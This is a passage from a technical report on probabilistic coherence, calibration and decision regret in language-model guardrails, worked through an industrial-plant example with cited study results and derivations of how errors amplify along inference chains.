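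Even the consistent cases had average errors of 0.21 to 0.41. An error of 0.41 is equivalent to saying 60% when the correct probability is 50%. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but Gemini's average error was 0.73 and GLM's was 0.41. Some of this error comes from how a model turns words like "usually" into numbers, and Potash's hidden figures are only one reasonable reading of those words.

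Andrews and Sarkar compared the accuracy of fifteen models using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A lower score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Ranking the models by inconsistency gave almost the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

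A rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, though. Inconsistency varied about a hundredfold between these models, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 could be distinguished by consistency but only 32 by Brier score. In this test, consistency was a good guide to how the models ranked in accuracy but a poor guide to how much their accuracy differed. Some models may have seen the test period's stock prices in training, which could have improved their accuracy.

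### What the answers alone can prove about calibration

Testing calibration normally requires outcomes, but Kato shows that a tester can sometimes prove miscalibration without them. The answers to a single question can't prove it unless the event is certain or impossible, because an event that a model always gives 30% might happen 30% of the time. With several related questions, one set of outcomes has to fit all the answers, and sometimes none can. The model's calibration error is then provably at least the smallest error that any possible outcomes would leave. Kato calls this minimum a certificate.

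A tester cannot use the measured inconsistency instead, as two counterexamples show. Suppose the model from the previous section, which gives an event 0% and 100% equally often but always gives its negation 50%, is right about the event every time. Both series are then calibrated, although no pair of answers adds up to 100%. Conversely, a model can be coherent on every input while its answers are unrelated to what happens. Every certificate for that model is zero, so a certificate of zero is not evidence of good calibration.

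A third example combines both kinds of error. The model gives one of four pairs of answers, each in a quarter of cases, and the last column lists the outcomes most favorable to the model.

| Answer for the event | Answer for its negation | Total | Most favourable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | event does not happen |
| 100% | 50% | 150% | event happens |
| 0% | 75% | 75% | event does not happen |
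| 100% | 25% | 125% | event happens |

With these outcomes, the answers for the event are always right. The negation is true in half of the cases where the model gives it 50%, so those answers are also calibrated. But it is always true where the model gives it 75% and never true where the model gives it 25%, so those answers are off by 25 points. They make up a quarter of all answers, so the average calibration error is 6.25 points, or 1/16. Kato proves that no other outcomes give a lower average.

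The average distance to coherence, by Kato's measure, is 3/16, three times as much. This figure is larger because it counts each case separately, whereas in calibration, errors can cancel between cases that receive the same answer. An auditor who reported 3/16 as the calibration error would be claiming more than can be proved from the answers. However, 3/16 is a valid minimum for the error under a stricter kind of calibration, which compares outcomes only among cases where the model gave the same pair of answers.

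The proven minimum can also be very sensitive to small changes in the model's answers. In the first counterexample it is zero, because every negation gets exactly 50%. If the negation instead got 49.9% when the event gets 0% and 50.1% when the event gets 100%, the errors could no longer cancel and the minimum would jump to just over 25 points. Rounding the answers to whole percentages would bring it back to zero. Kato therefore uses a weaker minimum that changes gradually with the answers, but it can be much lower. For the answers of 49.9% and 50.1%, it would be at most about 0.05 points with the settings Kato used on real systems.

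Kato applied this method to four systems that sorted news stories and encyclopedia entries into categories: the commercial decision model Jev, two small open models and an older text classifier. Each system answered 12 or 47 related questions about every text. All seven certificates in the main test were positive, from 0.029 for Jev on news to 0.194 for Qwen3.5-4B on the encyclopedia entries. Jev's certificate means that its answers about news differed from the true frequencies by at least 2.9 percentage points on average. An eighth combination, Jev on the encyclopedia entries, did not qualify for the main test because its pilot found nothing.

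Kato knew the correct categories and could therefore also estimate the actual calibration errors. The certificates were about 50% to 90% of these estimates. That is a large share for a method that uses no outcomes, but these systems were inconsistent in ways that the questions could expose.

A certificate applies to the average error over all the questions and cannot be assigned to any one of them. Kato proves that any single answer could still be perfectly calibrated, with all the error in the others. A positive certificate for the plant guardrail would prove that at least one of its estimates was miscalibrated, but its estimate of the probability of harm might still be calibrated.

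### Why coherent probabilities score better

The Brier score gives a more direct link between inconsistency and accuracy. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a better Brier score in every possible outcome. No other set scores better than a coherent one in every possible outcome.

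One of their examples has a probability of 95% for an event and 55% for a broader event that includes it. Suppose these are a model's probabilities that a pump will fail this month and that it will fail this year. The nearest coherent probabilities are 75% for both. The table gives the sum of the two squared errors.

| Outcome | Stated answers (95%, 55%) | Nearest coherent answers (75%, 75%) |
|---|---|---|
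| Pump fails this month | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| Pump fails later this year | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| Pump does not fail this year | 1.205 | 1.125 |

Dragonevskiy gives a short geometric proof. Treat each set of answers as a point, with one coordinate per question. Each possible outcome is a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, and the coherent sets fill the region between these outcome points. At the coherent point nearest to the stated answers, the line back to the stated answers and the line to any outcome point meet at 90 degrees or more. By Pythagoras' theorem,

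(old distance to the outcome)² ≥ (distance moved)² + (new distance to the outcome)².

The squared distance to an outcome point is the sum of squared errors, so the correction reduces that sum by at least the square of the distance moved, and no other set of answers could guarantee a larger reduction. For the pump, the guaranteed reduction is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, which is the improvement in the first and last rows of the table.

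The guaranteed gain in accuracy from correcting an inconsistency shrinks quickly as the inconsistency gets smaller. If the probabilities given for an event and its negation add up to 102%, lowering each by one percentage point is certain to reduce the sum of their squared errors, but only by 0.0002. A very strict tolerance therefore guarantees little extra accuracy, though it may be worth having for other reasons.

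The guarantee also applies only to the set of answers as a whole. If the pump fails this month, lowering this month's answer from 95% to 75% makes it worse, and the total improves only because the answer for the year gets better. If a guardrail uses only one answer, the correction is not guaranteed to improve it. Kato adds that making answers coherent can increase their calibration error.

The distance that defines the "nearest" set has to match the score. For the Brier score, that distance is the sum of squared changes. The largest-gap distance from the previous section does not give the same guarantee, because it ignores any change smaller than the largest one, so a "nearest" set may include needless changes to answers that were fine. Predd and colleagues prove their result for every proper scoring rule, meaning a score on which forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they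 hold. Each rule has its own matching distance.

### Whether less inconsistency is always better

Predd and colleagues compare an incoherent set of probabilities with a particular coherent set, so their theorem does not imply that the more consistent of two forecasters is more accurate. Suppose one model gives a change a 2% probability of harm and a 93% probability of no harm, while another gives 40% and 60%. Only the second model is coherent, but if the change turns out to be harmless, its squared errors add up to 0.32, compared with about 0.005 for the first.

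De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, find that whether reducing inconsistency guarantees greater accuracy depends on how one measures inconsistency and inaccuracy, and on the direction in which the probabilities move. With suitably matched measures, moving the probabilities straight towards the nearest coherent set of probabilities improves accuracy however events turn out, even if the move stops partway. Other moves that reduce inconsistency by the same amount may make the answers less accurate. Some pairs of measures conflict, which De Bona and Staffel regard as a possible reason to reject one of them.

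Making probabilities coherent can lead to a worse decision even when it is guaranteed to reduce their error. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* discusses someone who knows that a coin lands heads 20% of the time, but who gives 20% to heads and 20% to tails. The nearest coherent probabilities are 50% and 50%, which reduce the sum of squared errors from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands. Suppose this person must choose between a cautious bet, which pays 3 units on heads and 4 on tails, and a risky one, which loses 1 unit on heads and pays 6 on tails. The risky bet is better if the probability of heads is below one third. At the original 20%, the person correctly takes the risky bet, which averages 4.6 units. After moving to 50%, they take the cautious bet, which averages 3.8.

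The right correction is to leave heads at 20% and raise tails to 80%. This gives an expected sum of squared errors of 0.32, much better than 0.50, but it does not guarantee an improvement. If the coin landed heads, the sum would be 1.28. Finding this correction takes knowledge of the coin that the two inconsistent answers do not contain. Konek still concludes that if the scores for accuracy and for usefulness in decisions are similar enough, some path towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both.

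Chance also affects how inconsistent a forecaster looks. Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, points out that updating by Bayes' rule can make probabilities more or less coherent depending on what the new evidence is. For example, suppose a model gives an alarm a 20% probability of sounding, but gives 9% to "alarm and fault" and 9% to "alarm and no fault", which add up to 2 points less than 20%. If the alarm sounds, dividing each by 20% gives 45% for a fault and 45% for no fault, which add up to 10 points less than 100%. If the alarm stays silent, and the model's figures for that case are coherent, the gap disappears. A system could therefore pass a consistency test before the alarm and fail it afterwards without reasoning any differently.

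Pursuing consistency may also reduce accuracy. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that people with limited time often judge better by using a variety of methods, although different methods can give conflicting answers. An AI system might similarly use accident statistics for one question and an engineering simulation for another. Using a single crude method throughout would make its answers more consistent but possibly less accurate. The paper supports its argument with worked examples, not measurements of accuracy, and says that the tradeoff occurs often but not always.

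### Why error needs its own limit

If a tolerance for inconsistency were the only requirement, a developer could meet it by making a model more confident or less informative. When Dragonevskiy trained a model to avoid inconsistency, its inconsistency on negations fell about a hundredfold, but half of the training runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a calibration term to the training prevented this without reducing accuracy on the task.

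The plant operator therefore needs limits on both inconsistency and the error in the probability of harm. Testing the error requires recorded outcomes, or cases like Potash's where the correct probability can be calculated. Harmful outcomes accumulate slowly when their probability is low. Among 1,000 changes that the guardrail rates at 0.5%, only about five should be harmful, too few to distinguish 0.5% reliably from 1%. Consistency tests can run every day without waiting for accidents, but good results from them cannot replace a test of error.

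## Deriving a limit from the cost of a wrong decision

An operator who knows what each kind of wrong decision costs can work out how much error in a probability is acceptable. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, derive the starting point for any choice between acting and holding back. Let c₁ be the loss from acting when the event does not happen, and c₂ the loss from holding back when it does. If the event has probability p, acting loses (1 − p) × c₁ on average and holding back loses p × c₂. The two are equal at the decision threshold

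p* = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂),

and above it acting is better. At the industrial plant, acting means blocking a proposed change, so c₁ is 1, c₂ is 99 and p* = 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01.

### From an error to a loss

Regret is the extra expected loss from taking the worse action. Allowing a change at the plant loses 99p on average and blocking it loses 1 − p, so the difference is

99p − (1 − p) = 100p − 1 = 100 × (p − 0.01).

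The loss from a wrong decision is therefore 100 × |p − 0.01| units, where p is the correct probability of harm. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for a model that may answer a question or abstain. A right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses λ points. The regret, or loss from choosing the worse option, is (1 + λ) times the probability's distance from the threshold. With λ = 99, the factor is again 100.

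Suppose the guardrail's estimate is wrong by at most ε. The guardrail can choose the wrong action only if the threshold lies between the estimate and the correct probability. The correct probability is then within ε of the threshold, so the regret is at most 100ε. An operator who will accept a regret of up to 0.2 units on any one decision can therefore accept an error of up to 0.2 percentage points. The acceptable regret depends on how the operator divides the plant's total risk budget.

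The bound does not distinguish between wrongly allowing a change and wrongly blocking one. Wrongly allowing a change can lead to a loss of up to 99 units, while wrongly blocking one leads to a loss of at most 1, however bad the estimate, because the probability of harm cannot be lower than zero. An operator could therefore reasonably set a stricter limit on underestimates of harm than on overestimates.

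### Treating an inconsistency as an error

A consistency test measures the gap between answers, which gives only a minimum for the error. To get a maximum, the operator has to assume something about where the truth lies, usually that the nearest coherent probabilities are correct. Each stated probability is then wrong by at most the distance to coherence, so a distance of t causes a loss of at most 100t units.

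For example, suppose a model gives a change a 0.5% probability of harm and a 97.1% probability of no harm. The nearest coherent probabilities are 1.7% and 98.3%, each 1.2 percentage points from the model's figure. The guardrail uses the 0.5% and allows the change. If 1.7% is correct, the regret is 0.7 units, which is within the bound of 1.2. But if the 97.1% is correct, the probability of harm is 2.9% and the regret is 1.9 units, which is over the bound.

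An operator who assumes only that one of the two answers is right must allow for an error as large as the whole gap of 2.4 points, so the tolerance has to be halved. If both answers are wrong in the same direction, even a strict limit on inconsistency does not cap the loss.

### Why the same gap can be harmless or decisive

The table shows four cases in which the stated probability of harm differs by 2 percentage points from the nearest coherent probability, which is assumed to be correct.

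| Stated probability | Coherent probability | Guardrail's action | Better action | Regret (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | block | block | 0 |
| 2.9% | 0.9% | block | allow | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | allow | block | 1.1 |
| 0.9% | 2.9% | allow | block | 1.9 |

An inconsistency affects the decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, a guardrail that puts the probability of harm at 50% makes the wrong decision only if its estimate is more than 49 points too high, whereas an estimate of 0.9% leads to the wrong decision if it is just over 0.1 points too low.

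A limit in percentage points also loses its meaning when harms become rarer and more serious. Suppose that a harmful change at another plant would lose 9,999 units. The threshold is then 0.01% and the regret is 10,000 × |p − 0.0001|, so a tolerance of 0.2 points, which kept the loss to 0.2 units at the first plant, would allow a loss of 20 units. Because c₁ + c₂ equals c₁/p*, the regret can also be written as

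regret = c₁ × |p/p* − 1|.

In this form the loss depends on the ratio of the correct probability to the threshold. To keep the regret below 0.2 units when either plant wrongly allows a change, the correct probability must be no more than 1.2 times the threshold. For small probabilities, a ratio of 1.2 is a difference of about 0.18 in log-odds, so both plants can use the same limit in log-odds but not in percentage points.

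The choice of scale also affects how to read published measurements. Potash's gaps for GPT-6.1 Sol suggest that an estimate of just under 1% might have been 1.08% or 2.5% by another route, depending on the scale on which those gaps hold at low probabilities. If the other route is correct, the loss from allowing the change is about 0.08 units in the first case and 1.5 in the second. The model would therefore meet a limit of 0.2 units in the first case but exceed it in the second.

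A log-odds limit also has a drawback, because it can flag disagreements that don't affect the decision. For example, answers of 40% and 60% differ by 0.81, far over a limit of 0.18, but the guardrail blocks the change at either figure. It makes sense to apply the limit only when at least one of the conflicting answers is near or below the threshold.

### Worst-case and average regret

Most decisions lose far less than the worst-case bound of 100ε. Suppose operators propose 10,000 changes a year, and for 400 of them the correct probabilities of harm are spread evenly between 1% and 2%. If the guardrail understates every probability by 0.5 points, it wrongly allows the 200 changes between 1% and 1.5%. The regret for each of these ranges from 0 to 0.5 units and averages 0.25, so the loss for the year is 50 units. That is 0.005 units per proposed change, one hundredth of the worst-case bound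 of 0.5.

Halving the error to 0.25 points would halve the number of wrongly allowed changes and also halve their average regret, so the yearly loss would fall to a quarter, 12.5 units. More generally,

average regret = 50 × d × ε²,

where d is the share of cases just above the threshold per unit of probability. Here d is 0.04/0.01, or 4. Errors in both directions do not cancel out, because regret is never negative.

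A much looser tolerance looks acceptable when judged by the average loss, but that average depends on d, which can shift with the changes people propose. Engineers whose proposal has been blocked may adjust it until it passes, which would concentrate proposals around the threshold. If all 10,000 changes lay between 1% and 2%, the same error of 0.5 points would cause a loss of 1,250 units a year. An operator who monitors the mix of cases can reasonably use the average to estimate ongoing losses, but the worst case is a safer basis when a single decision could cause an unacceptable loss.

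### Counting only inconsistency that changes the action

Reason and colleagues define when a model's inconsistency over time is harmless. Wherever the decision uses the model's current prediction, they replace it with the average of the predictions the model expects to make later. If the chosen action stays the same, they call the model action coherent for that decision.

In the earlier example, a model puts the probability of a fault at 30% today, but its expected probability after a test is 35%. Suppose the operator must order a spare part before the test, and the order is worthwhile if the probability of a fault is above one third. The operator would not order at 30% but would at 35%, so the model is not action coherent. If ordering were worthwhile above 1%, the operator would order at both probabilities, and the model would be action coherent. The same check works for other kinds of inconsistency,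 by comparing the action at the stated probability with the action at the nearest coherent probability.

With more than two options, the risk of a wrong choice depends on how the inconsistency varies between them. A model that overstates the risk of every maintenance plan by 3 percentage points will still pick the least risky plan. But a constant shift does cause errors in a guardrail with a fixed threshold, because it moves some cases across the threshold.

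Reason and colleagues tested how often inconsistency changes decisions in experimental design, where a model chooses which data to collect next. Several standard formulas score each option by how much it should reduce uncertainty, and for a coherent model they always agree. One formula starts from the uncertainty in the current prediction, while another starts from the uncertainty in the average of the expected later predictions. When a simplified Bayesian model used the first formula to choose 100 data points, it got worse data than random selection would have. When it used the second, it did almost as well as an exact Bayesian model.

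They then compared eight approximate models on 1,000 simulated tasks. Depending on the model, the two formulas selected different data in 26% to 80% of decisions, and the first did worse on average. A third formula differed from the second in only 1% to 20% of decisions, because the effect of a small inconsistency on the third formula is proportional to the square of the inconsistency. An operator may therefore be able to reduce the damage by changing the decision rule, without making the model more consistent.

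The incoherence ratio, the paper's measure of inconsistency over time, correlated well with the distortion in the first formula's scores (rank correlation 0.73). But it was unrelated to the loss from a changed choice, which depended mainly on the model's accuracy. Two of the models had about the same ratio, yet the formulas disagreed on 80% of decisions for one and 26% for the other, and the loss from a disagreement was more than eight times as large for the first model. In the plant's regret formula, too, once an inconsistency has changed the action, the loss depends on how far the correct probability is from 1%, not on the size of the inconsistency.

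These were statistical models choosing data, so the percentages do not apply to a chat model in a guardrail. Action coherence also depends on the threshold. If the operator decides that a harmful change would lose 199 units instead of 99, the threshold drops to 0.5%, and inconsistencies that were harmless may start to change decisions. It is worth recording all inconsistencies, including the harmless ones, so that the operator can repeat the check when the losses change.

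### When the model makes the choice itself

The regret bound assumes that a fixed rule makes the choice, so it does not cover a model that makes the choice itself and acts against its stated probability. In the diagnosis tests in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues checked whether models' decisions fitted their stated probabilities and whether those probabilities obeyed the law of total probability. Models that did well on the first check did not necessarily do well on the second, so an operator has to test for both kinds of consistency.

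Wang and colleagues tested whether models become more cautious when errors cost more. Ten models could answer or abstain, and the prompt set the penalty for a wrong answer at anything from 0.1 to 100 points. The models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, their choices matched their stated confidence in only 12% to 62% of cases when the penalty was 10 or more. Applying the confidence threshold outside the model improved all ten scores, but they stayed below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. They stayed negative because the models' stated confidence was far too high, which an external rule cannot correct.

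*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* reports that when six small models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. The probabilities also changed by 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for chance, when the prompt mentioned gains and losses but the evidence stayed the same. This suggests asking for the probability in a separate query that does not mention the stakes. Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on worked calculations. In three of the larger ones, this reduced the contradiction rate to below 2%, compared with 5% to 8% for step-by-step reasoning alone. The improvement was less reliable when the prompt described the losses in a way the models had not seen in training.

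Larger models do better, but not reliably. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated the losses that best explain the diagnoses of four models, including two versions of GPT-5. With those losses, the stated probabilities accounted for 61% to 82% of decisions. That share rose to between 85% and 100% when the prompt included the model's own probability. The losses that the models reported using accounted for only 24% to 60% of decisions, so asking a model is a poor way to find out how it weighs the two kinds of error.

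An operator can also tell the model what the losses are. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this for emergency triage in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, with instructions that a missed emergency was up to 100 times as serious as an unnecessary referral. The top of that range is close to the plant's ratio of 99. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the instructions closely over most of the range when they could reason first. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted to them. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. If a guardrail model behaved as though the ratio were 19 when the operator had specified 99, its threshold would be 5%. It would allow a change with a 4% probability of harm, for a regret of 3 units.

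A fixed threshold outside the model avoids this problem. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues also chose thresholds from cases that doctors had already reviewed, instead of calculating them from the losses. Thresholds chosen this way can compensate for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low, provided that the probabilities still rank cases well and the pattern of error stays stable. The main set of 576 cases contained 64 clear emergencies. A plant where few changes turn out harmful would take years to collect that many harmful changes.

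A mismatch between a model's probabilities and its actions can be reasonable. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models choosing batches of experiments left out a highest-rated option 35% of the time. Trying less promising options can be a sensible way to learn, but a guardrail has no comparable reason to allow a change it rates as too dangerous.

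### The objection that inconsistency costs people little

The regret bound gives the largest loss an inconsistency could cause, but it doesn't show that inconsistency causes losses in practice. *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, a 2016 review by the psychologists Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, found very little evidence that it does for people. The review looked for "money pumps", in which people with circular preferences keep paying to swap one option for another and end up poorer. None of the 107 articles it found demonstrated one. It also found 1,036 articles on preferences that change with the method of asking, such as choosing one lottery over another but putting a higher price on the one rejected. Only four measured a loss, and in those experiments people soon learned to avoid or reduce it. In one, the share of such reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of losing money.

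Arkes and his co-authors then asked about 1,000 researchers for examples of harm. The closest example was a pair of experiments in which people placed bets that broke a law of probability. They acknowledge that a lack of evidence of harm does not prove that there is none, since most studies did not test for it.

Their objection also concerns accuracy. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about screening for prostate cancer. According to Arkes and colleagues, the correlation between the consistency and the accuracy of their answers was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In another of their examples, someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% probability that it does, has coherent but disastrous beliefs. Someone who gives a 99.9% probability that it does and a 1% probability that it does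 not is incoherent, but would make the right decision about treatment.

That second person is action coherent, because treatment is the better choice at both 99.9% and 99%. The same figures could matter at the plant. If a model gave 99.9% to "no harm" and 1% to "harm", the first answer would imply a 0.1% probability of harm, well inside the safe range, while the second would be exactly on the threshold. The treatment example shows that inconsistency is often harmless, as the regret formula already implies, but not that it is harmless for rare and serious events.

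The finding that inconsistency is uncorrelated with accuracy does not seem to apply to language models. In the tests by Potash and by Andrews and Sarkar, greater inconsistency usually went with lower accuracy.

The evidence that people learn is also less reassuring when a machine supplies the probabilities. People in the experiments lost money repeatedly and could see why. In the example with 10,000 changes a year, the 200 wrongly allowed changes have an average harm probability of 1.25%, so about 2.5 of them would be expected to cause harm, compared with 2 if the probability were exactly 1%. Nobody could notice that difference in a year of records, and the model would not learn from it unless someone retrained it.

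The number of decisions matters too, because small losses add up. The average loss in the example stays at 0.005 units per change, but a company that used the same guardrail at a hundred such plants would lose 5,000 units a year. Much of the cost of finding and correcting the fault would be the same as for one plant. The company may therefore have good reason to correct it, if the remedy adds little to the cost of each decision, whereas a person deciding once about a screening test has little reason to spend days making their beliefs consistent.

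Arkes and colleagues accept that consistency is valuable where it serves a purpose, such as equal treatment in court. In an experiment with realistic rape cases, 45% of legal professionals found the defendant guilty when the DNA evidence was presented as conditional probabilities, compared with 32% when the same evidence was presented as counts of people. An automated system can treat people unequally in a similar way if it refers one patient to hospital and sends home another with the same symptoms because their notes are worded differently. This adds little to the regret formula's result when the patients are close to the threshold, because either decision then has almost the same expected loss.

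## How small inconsistencies grow along a chain of inferences

The regret bound depends on the error in the probability that a guardrail compares with its threshold. At the plant, that probability comes from ten levels of sub-questions, so an inconsistency that is negligible at one level may cause a large error in the final probability. The amplification factor is the ratio of the error in the final result to the original error in the step where it began. It depends on how the system builds its answer, and the table shows five common designs.

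| How the system builds its answer | How inconsistencies grow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splits a question into nested sub-questions | They add up across levels | 0.1 points at each of 10 levels: up to 1 point |
| Deduces a conclusion from uncertain premises | They add up, and lower the minimum confidence in the conclusion | 1 point at each of 10 steps: a minimum 10 points lower |
| Divides by the probability of a rare event | The division multiplies them | Event with a 1% probability: 100 times |
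| Updates one probability repeatedly | With the number of updates, or its square root | 25 updates off by 0.1 in log-odds: 2.5, or about 0.5 |
| Reads its own earlier output | They can grow exponentially or shrink | Over 10 steps, 14 times at a factor of 1.3 per step, or 0.03 times at 0.7 |

### Nested sub-questions

The plant guardrail relies on the law of total probability at every level. Suppose its model's direct estimate of the probability of harm is 1.0%. The model also gives a 10% probability that a relief valve is stuck, with a 4.5% probability of harm if it is and 0.5% if it isn't. The weighted average of these is 0.9%. When the system splits each case further, the parts average 4.4% for a stuck valve and 0.4% for a working one, so the estimate becomes 0.1 × 4.4% + 0.9 × 0.4% = 0.8%. Each split changed an answer by only 0.1 percentage points, but two levels of splitting lowered the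 overall estimate by 0.2 points.

In general, n levels that each break the law by at most δ can change the estimate by at most nδ. To prove this, let q(X | h) be the model's probability for X in circumstances h, and let q(z | h) be the weight it gives to a further circumstance z. The assumption is that

|q(X | h) − Σ q(z | h) × q(X | h, z)| ≤ δ for every h,

where the sum runs over z and the weights q(z | h) add up to 1. Let Dₖ be the estimate after k levels of splitting, so that D₀ is the direct answer and Dₙ is the fully decomposed one. Moving from Dₖ to Dₖ₊₁ replaces each answer q(X | h) with the average of its parts, a change of at most δ. The estimate is a weighted average of these answers, so it also changes by at most δ. Adding the n changes gives

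|D₀ − Dₙ| ≤ nδ.

The growth is only linear because an average cannot be further off than its worst component. This holds only if the weights add up to 100%. Jev's separate answers for three labels added up to 114% on average. If a guardrail used weights with that total without rescaling them, ten levels would multiply the estimate by 1.14¹⁰, or about 3.7, and a correct estimate of 0.5% would come out as 1.9%.

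The estimate moves by the full nδ only if every level errs in the same direction. Potash found that the persistent inconsistency of most models had little common direction, so the typical change should be smaller. But a difference of 0.1 points at each of ten levels could still add up to 1 point, which is the guardrail's entire threshold.

For rare harms, a limit on the ratio between each answer and the average of its parts is more useful. If that ratio is never more than 1 + r, the same argument shows that the direct answer is at most (1 + r)ⁿ times the decomposed one after n levels. A 2% discrepancy per level can grow to 22% over ten levels. GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap of 0.08 in log-odds is a discrepancy of about 8% when probabilities are small. If that gap also held for rare events and was always in the same direction, the two estimates would differ by a factor of 2.2 after ten levels.

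### Deductions from uncertain premises

Some systems infer a conclusion from premises, for instance that a change is safe because the relief valve works and the pressure will stay within what the valve can release. If the conclusion follows logically, it can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that the conclusion is false is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false, which is the philosopher Ernest Adams's additive bound. If two premises each have a probability of 99%, the conclusion has a probability of at least 98%.

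Dragonevskiy extends the bound to models that are not quite coherent, by letting each stated conclusion fall short of Adams's minimum by up to δ. Consider a chain that starts from a claim ψ₀ and reaches ψₙ after n deductions. Each deduction uses the previous conclusion and up to m further premises, whose probabilities are at least 1 − ε. A single step can raise the model's doubt by at most mε + δ, so over the whole chain

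1 − q(ψₙ) ≤ (1 − q(ψ₀)) + n(mε + δ).

Suppose the starting claim has a probability of 99%, and each of ten steps adds one premise at 99.5% and allows an inconsistency of 1 point. The bound on doubt is

0.01 + 10 × (0.005 + 0.01) = 0.16.

The model's probability for the conclusion may be as much as 16 percentage points below 100%. The starting claim contributes 1 point of this, the added premises 5 and the inconsistency 10. A coherent model would have to give the conclusion at least 94%, but this one may give it as little as 84%.

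The bound sets a minimum for confidence but no maximum, so a model that gave the conclusion 99.99% would satisfy every inequality in the chain. That answer can even be coherent, because a conclusion may be true even if the argument for it fails. For example, the change might be harmless despite a stuck relief valve if the pressure never rises. Dragonevskiy adds that overstated confidence is a detectable inconsistency, but detecting it takes a rule that sets an upper limit, such as the rule that "both valves work" cannot be more probable than "the first valve works".

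For the plant, this does not limit the more serious mistake, which is too much confidence that a change is safe. The bound for nested sub-questions limits both overestimates and underestimates, so it is safer to estimate the probability of harm from its parts than to deduce that a change is safe.

### Conditioning on a rare event

The probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

and dividing by a small P(B) magnifies any error in the numerator. Suppose a model gives an alarm a 1% probability of sounding, and gives 0.5% to the alarm sounding because of a real fault. Once the alarm sounds, the probability of a fault is 0.005/0.01, or 50%. If the model had given 0.7% instead of 0.5%, the result would be 70%. A change of 0.002 in P(A and B) has moved P(A | B) by 0.2, so the amplification factor is 1/P(B), or 100.

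Errors in P(B) matter too. If P(A and B) is off by x and P(B) is off by y, the result changes by

(x − P(A | B) × y) / (P(B) + y).

If the fault figure is 0.002 too high and the alarm figure is 0.002 too low, the reported probability of a fault rises by (0.002 + 0.001)/0.008 = 0.375, from 50% to 87.5%.

This amplification does no harm before the alarm sounds. The law of total probability multiplies the conditional probability by the 1% chance of an alarm, which reduces the error of 0.2 back to 0.002. The full error appears when the alarm sounds, which is when the operator most needs the number.

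Asking the model directly for the probability of a fault given the alarm avoids the division. But if the direct answer were 70% while the model's other figures implied 50%, the corresponding probabilities of "alarm and fault" would differ by only 0.2 percentage points. A consistency test that tolerates differences of 0.5 points in the unconditional probabilities would miss this. For a system that responds to rare alarms, the test has to compare the probabilities conditional on the alarm.

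### Repeated updates

A monitoring system may revise one probability every time a sensor reading arrives. In log-odds, Bayes' rule is an addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log [P(reading | fault) / P(reading | no fault)].

An error in one update therefore stays in the total, and later errors add to it. Suppose that each of 25 updates is off by 0.1, roughly the difference between 1% and 1.1%. If all the errors are in the same direction, the total error is 25 × 0.1 = 2.5. If they are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, they partly cancel, and the typical total error is 0.1 × √25 = 0.5. Engineers use the same two calculations to combine the tolerances of machine parts.

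Suppose a change is exactly on the plant's threshold, with a correct probability of 1% after 25 readings. Independent errors would typically leave the system's figure between 0.6% and 1.6%. Errors that all push in the same direction would make it 11% or 0.08%. At 0.08%, the change would appear to have a twelvefold margin of safety.

Real errors probably have a shared part and an independent part. With a shared part of 0.02 per update and an independent part of 0.1, each contributes about 0.5 after 25 updates. After 100 updates, the shared part contributes 2.0 and the independent part 1.0. Averaging over wordings reduces only wording noise, so it helps least in the longest chains.

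Only measurement can show whether the errors add up in full or to a smaller total. Potash's residuals had no common direction, which might suggest the smaller total, but they came from different items. A monitoring system gives the model almost the same question every time, so an error specific to that question would recur. Potash and colleagues also found that models tend to move further in the direction they already lean. Without measurements from the system itself, it is prudent to assume that the errors add up in full.

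### Models that read their own output

A language model that reasons in steps reads its earlier steps before writing the next one, so a mistake can change everything that follows. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound for models that reason this way. The bound uses the sensitivity of each step to each earlier one, defined as the largest change in the later step per unit of change in the earlier step. An error can travel from step t to the last step, T, along many routes, each of which may skip some of the steps between. Multiplying the sensitivities along each route and adding the products gives the factor ρₜ.

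The bound concerns the gap between two average losses at the last step, L when the model reads its own earlier steps and L* when it reads correct ones:

|L − L*| ≤ C₁ Σ ρₜ εₜ + (C₁C₂/2) Σ ρₜ (r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁)².

Here εₜ is the largest error at step t when the earlier steps are correct, and rₜ is the largest error at step t when the model generated those steps itself. C₁ measures how strongly the loss responds to the output. The second sum accounts for sensitivities that change as errors build up, at a rate of at most C₂.

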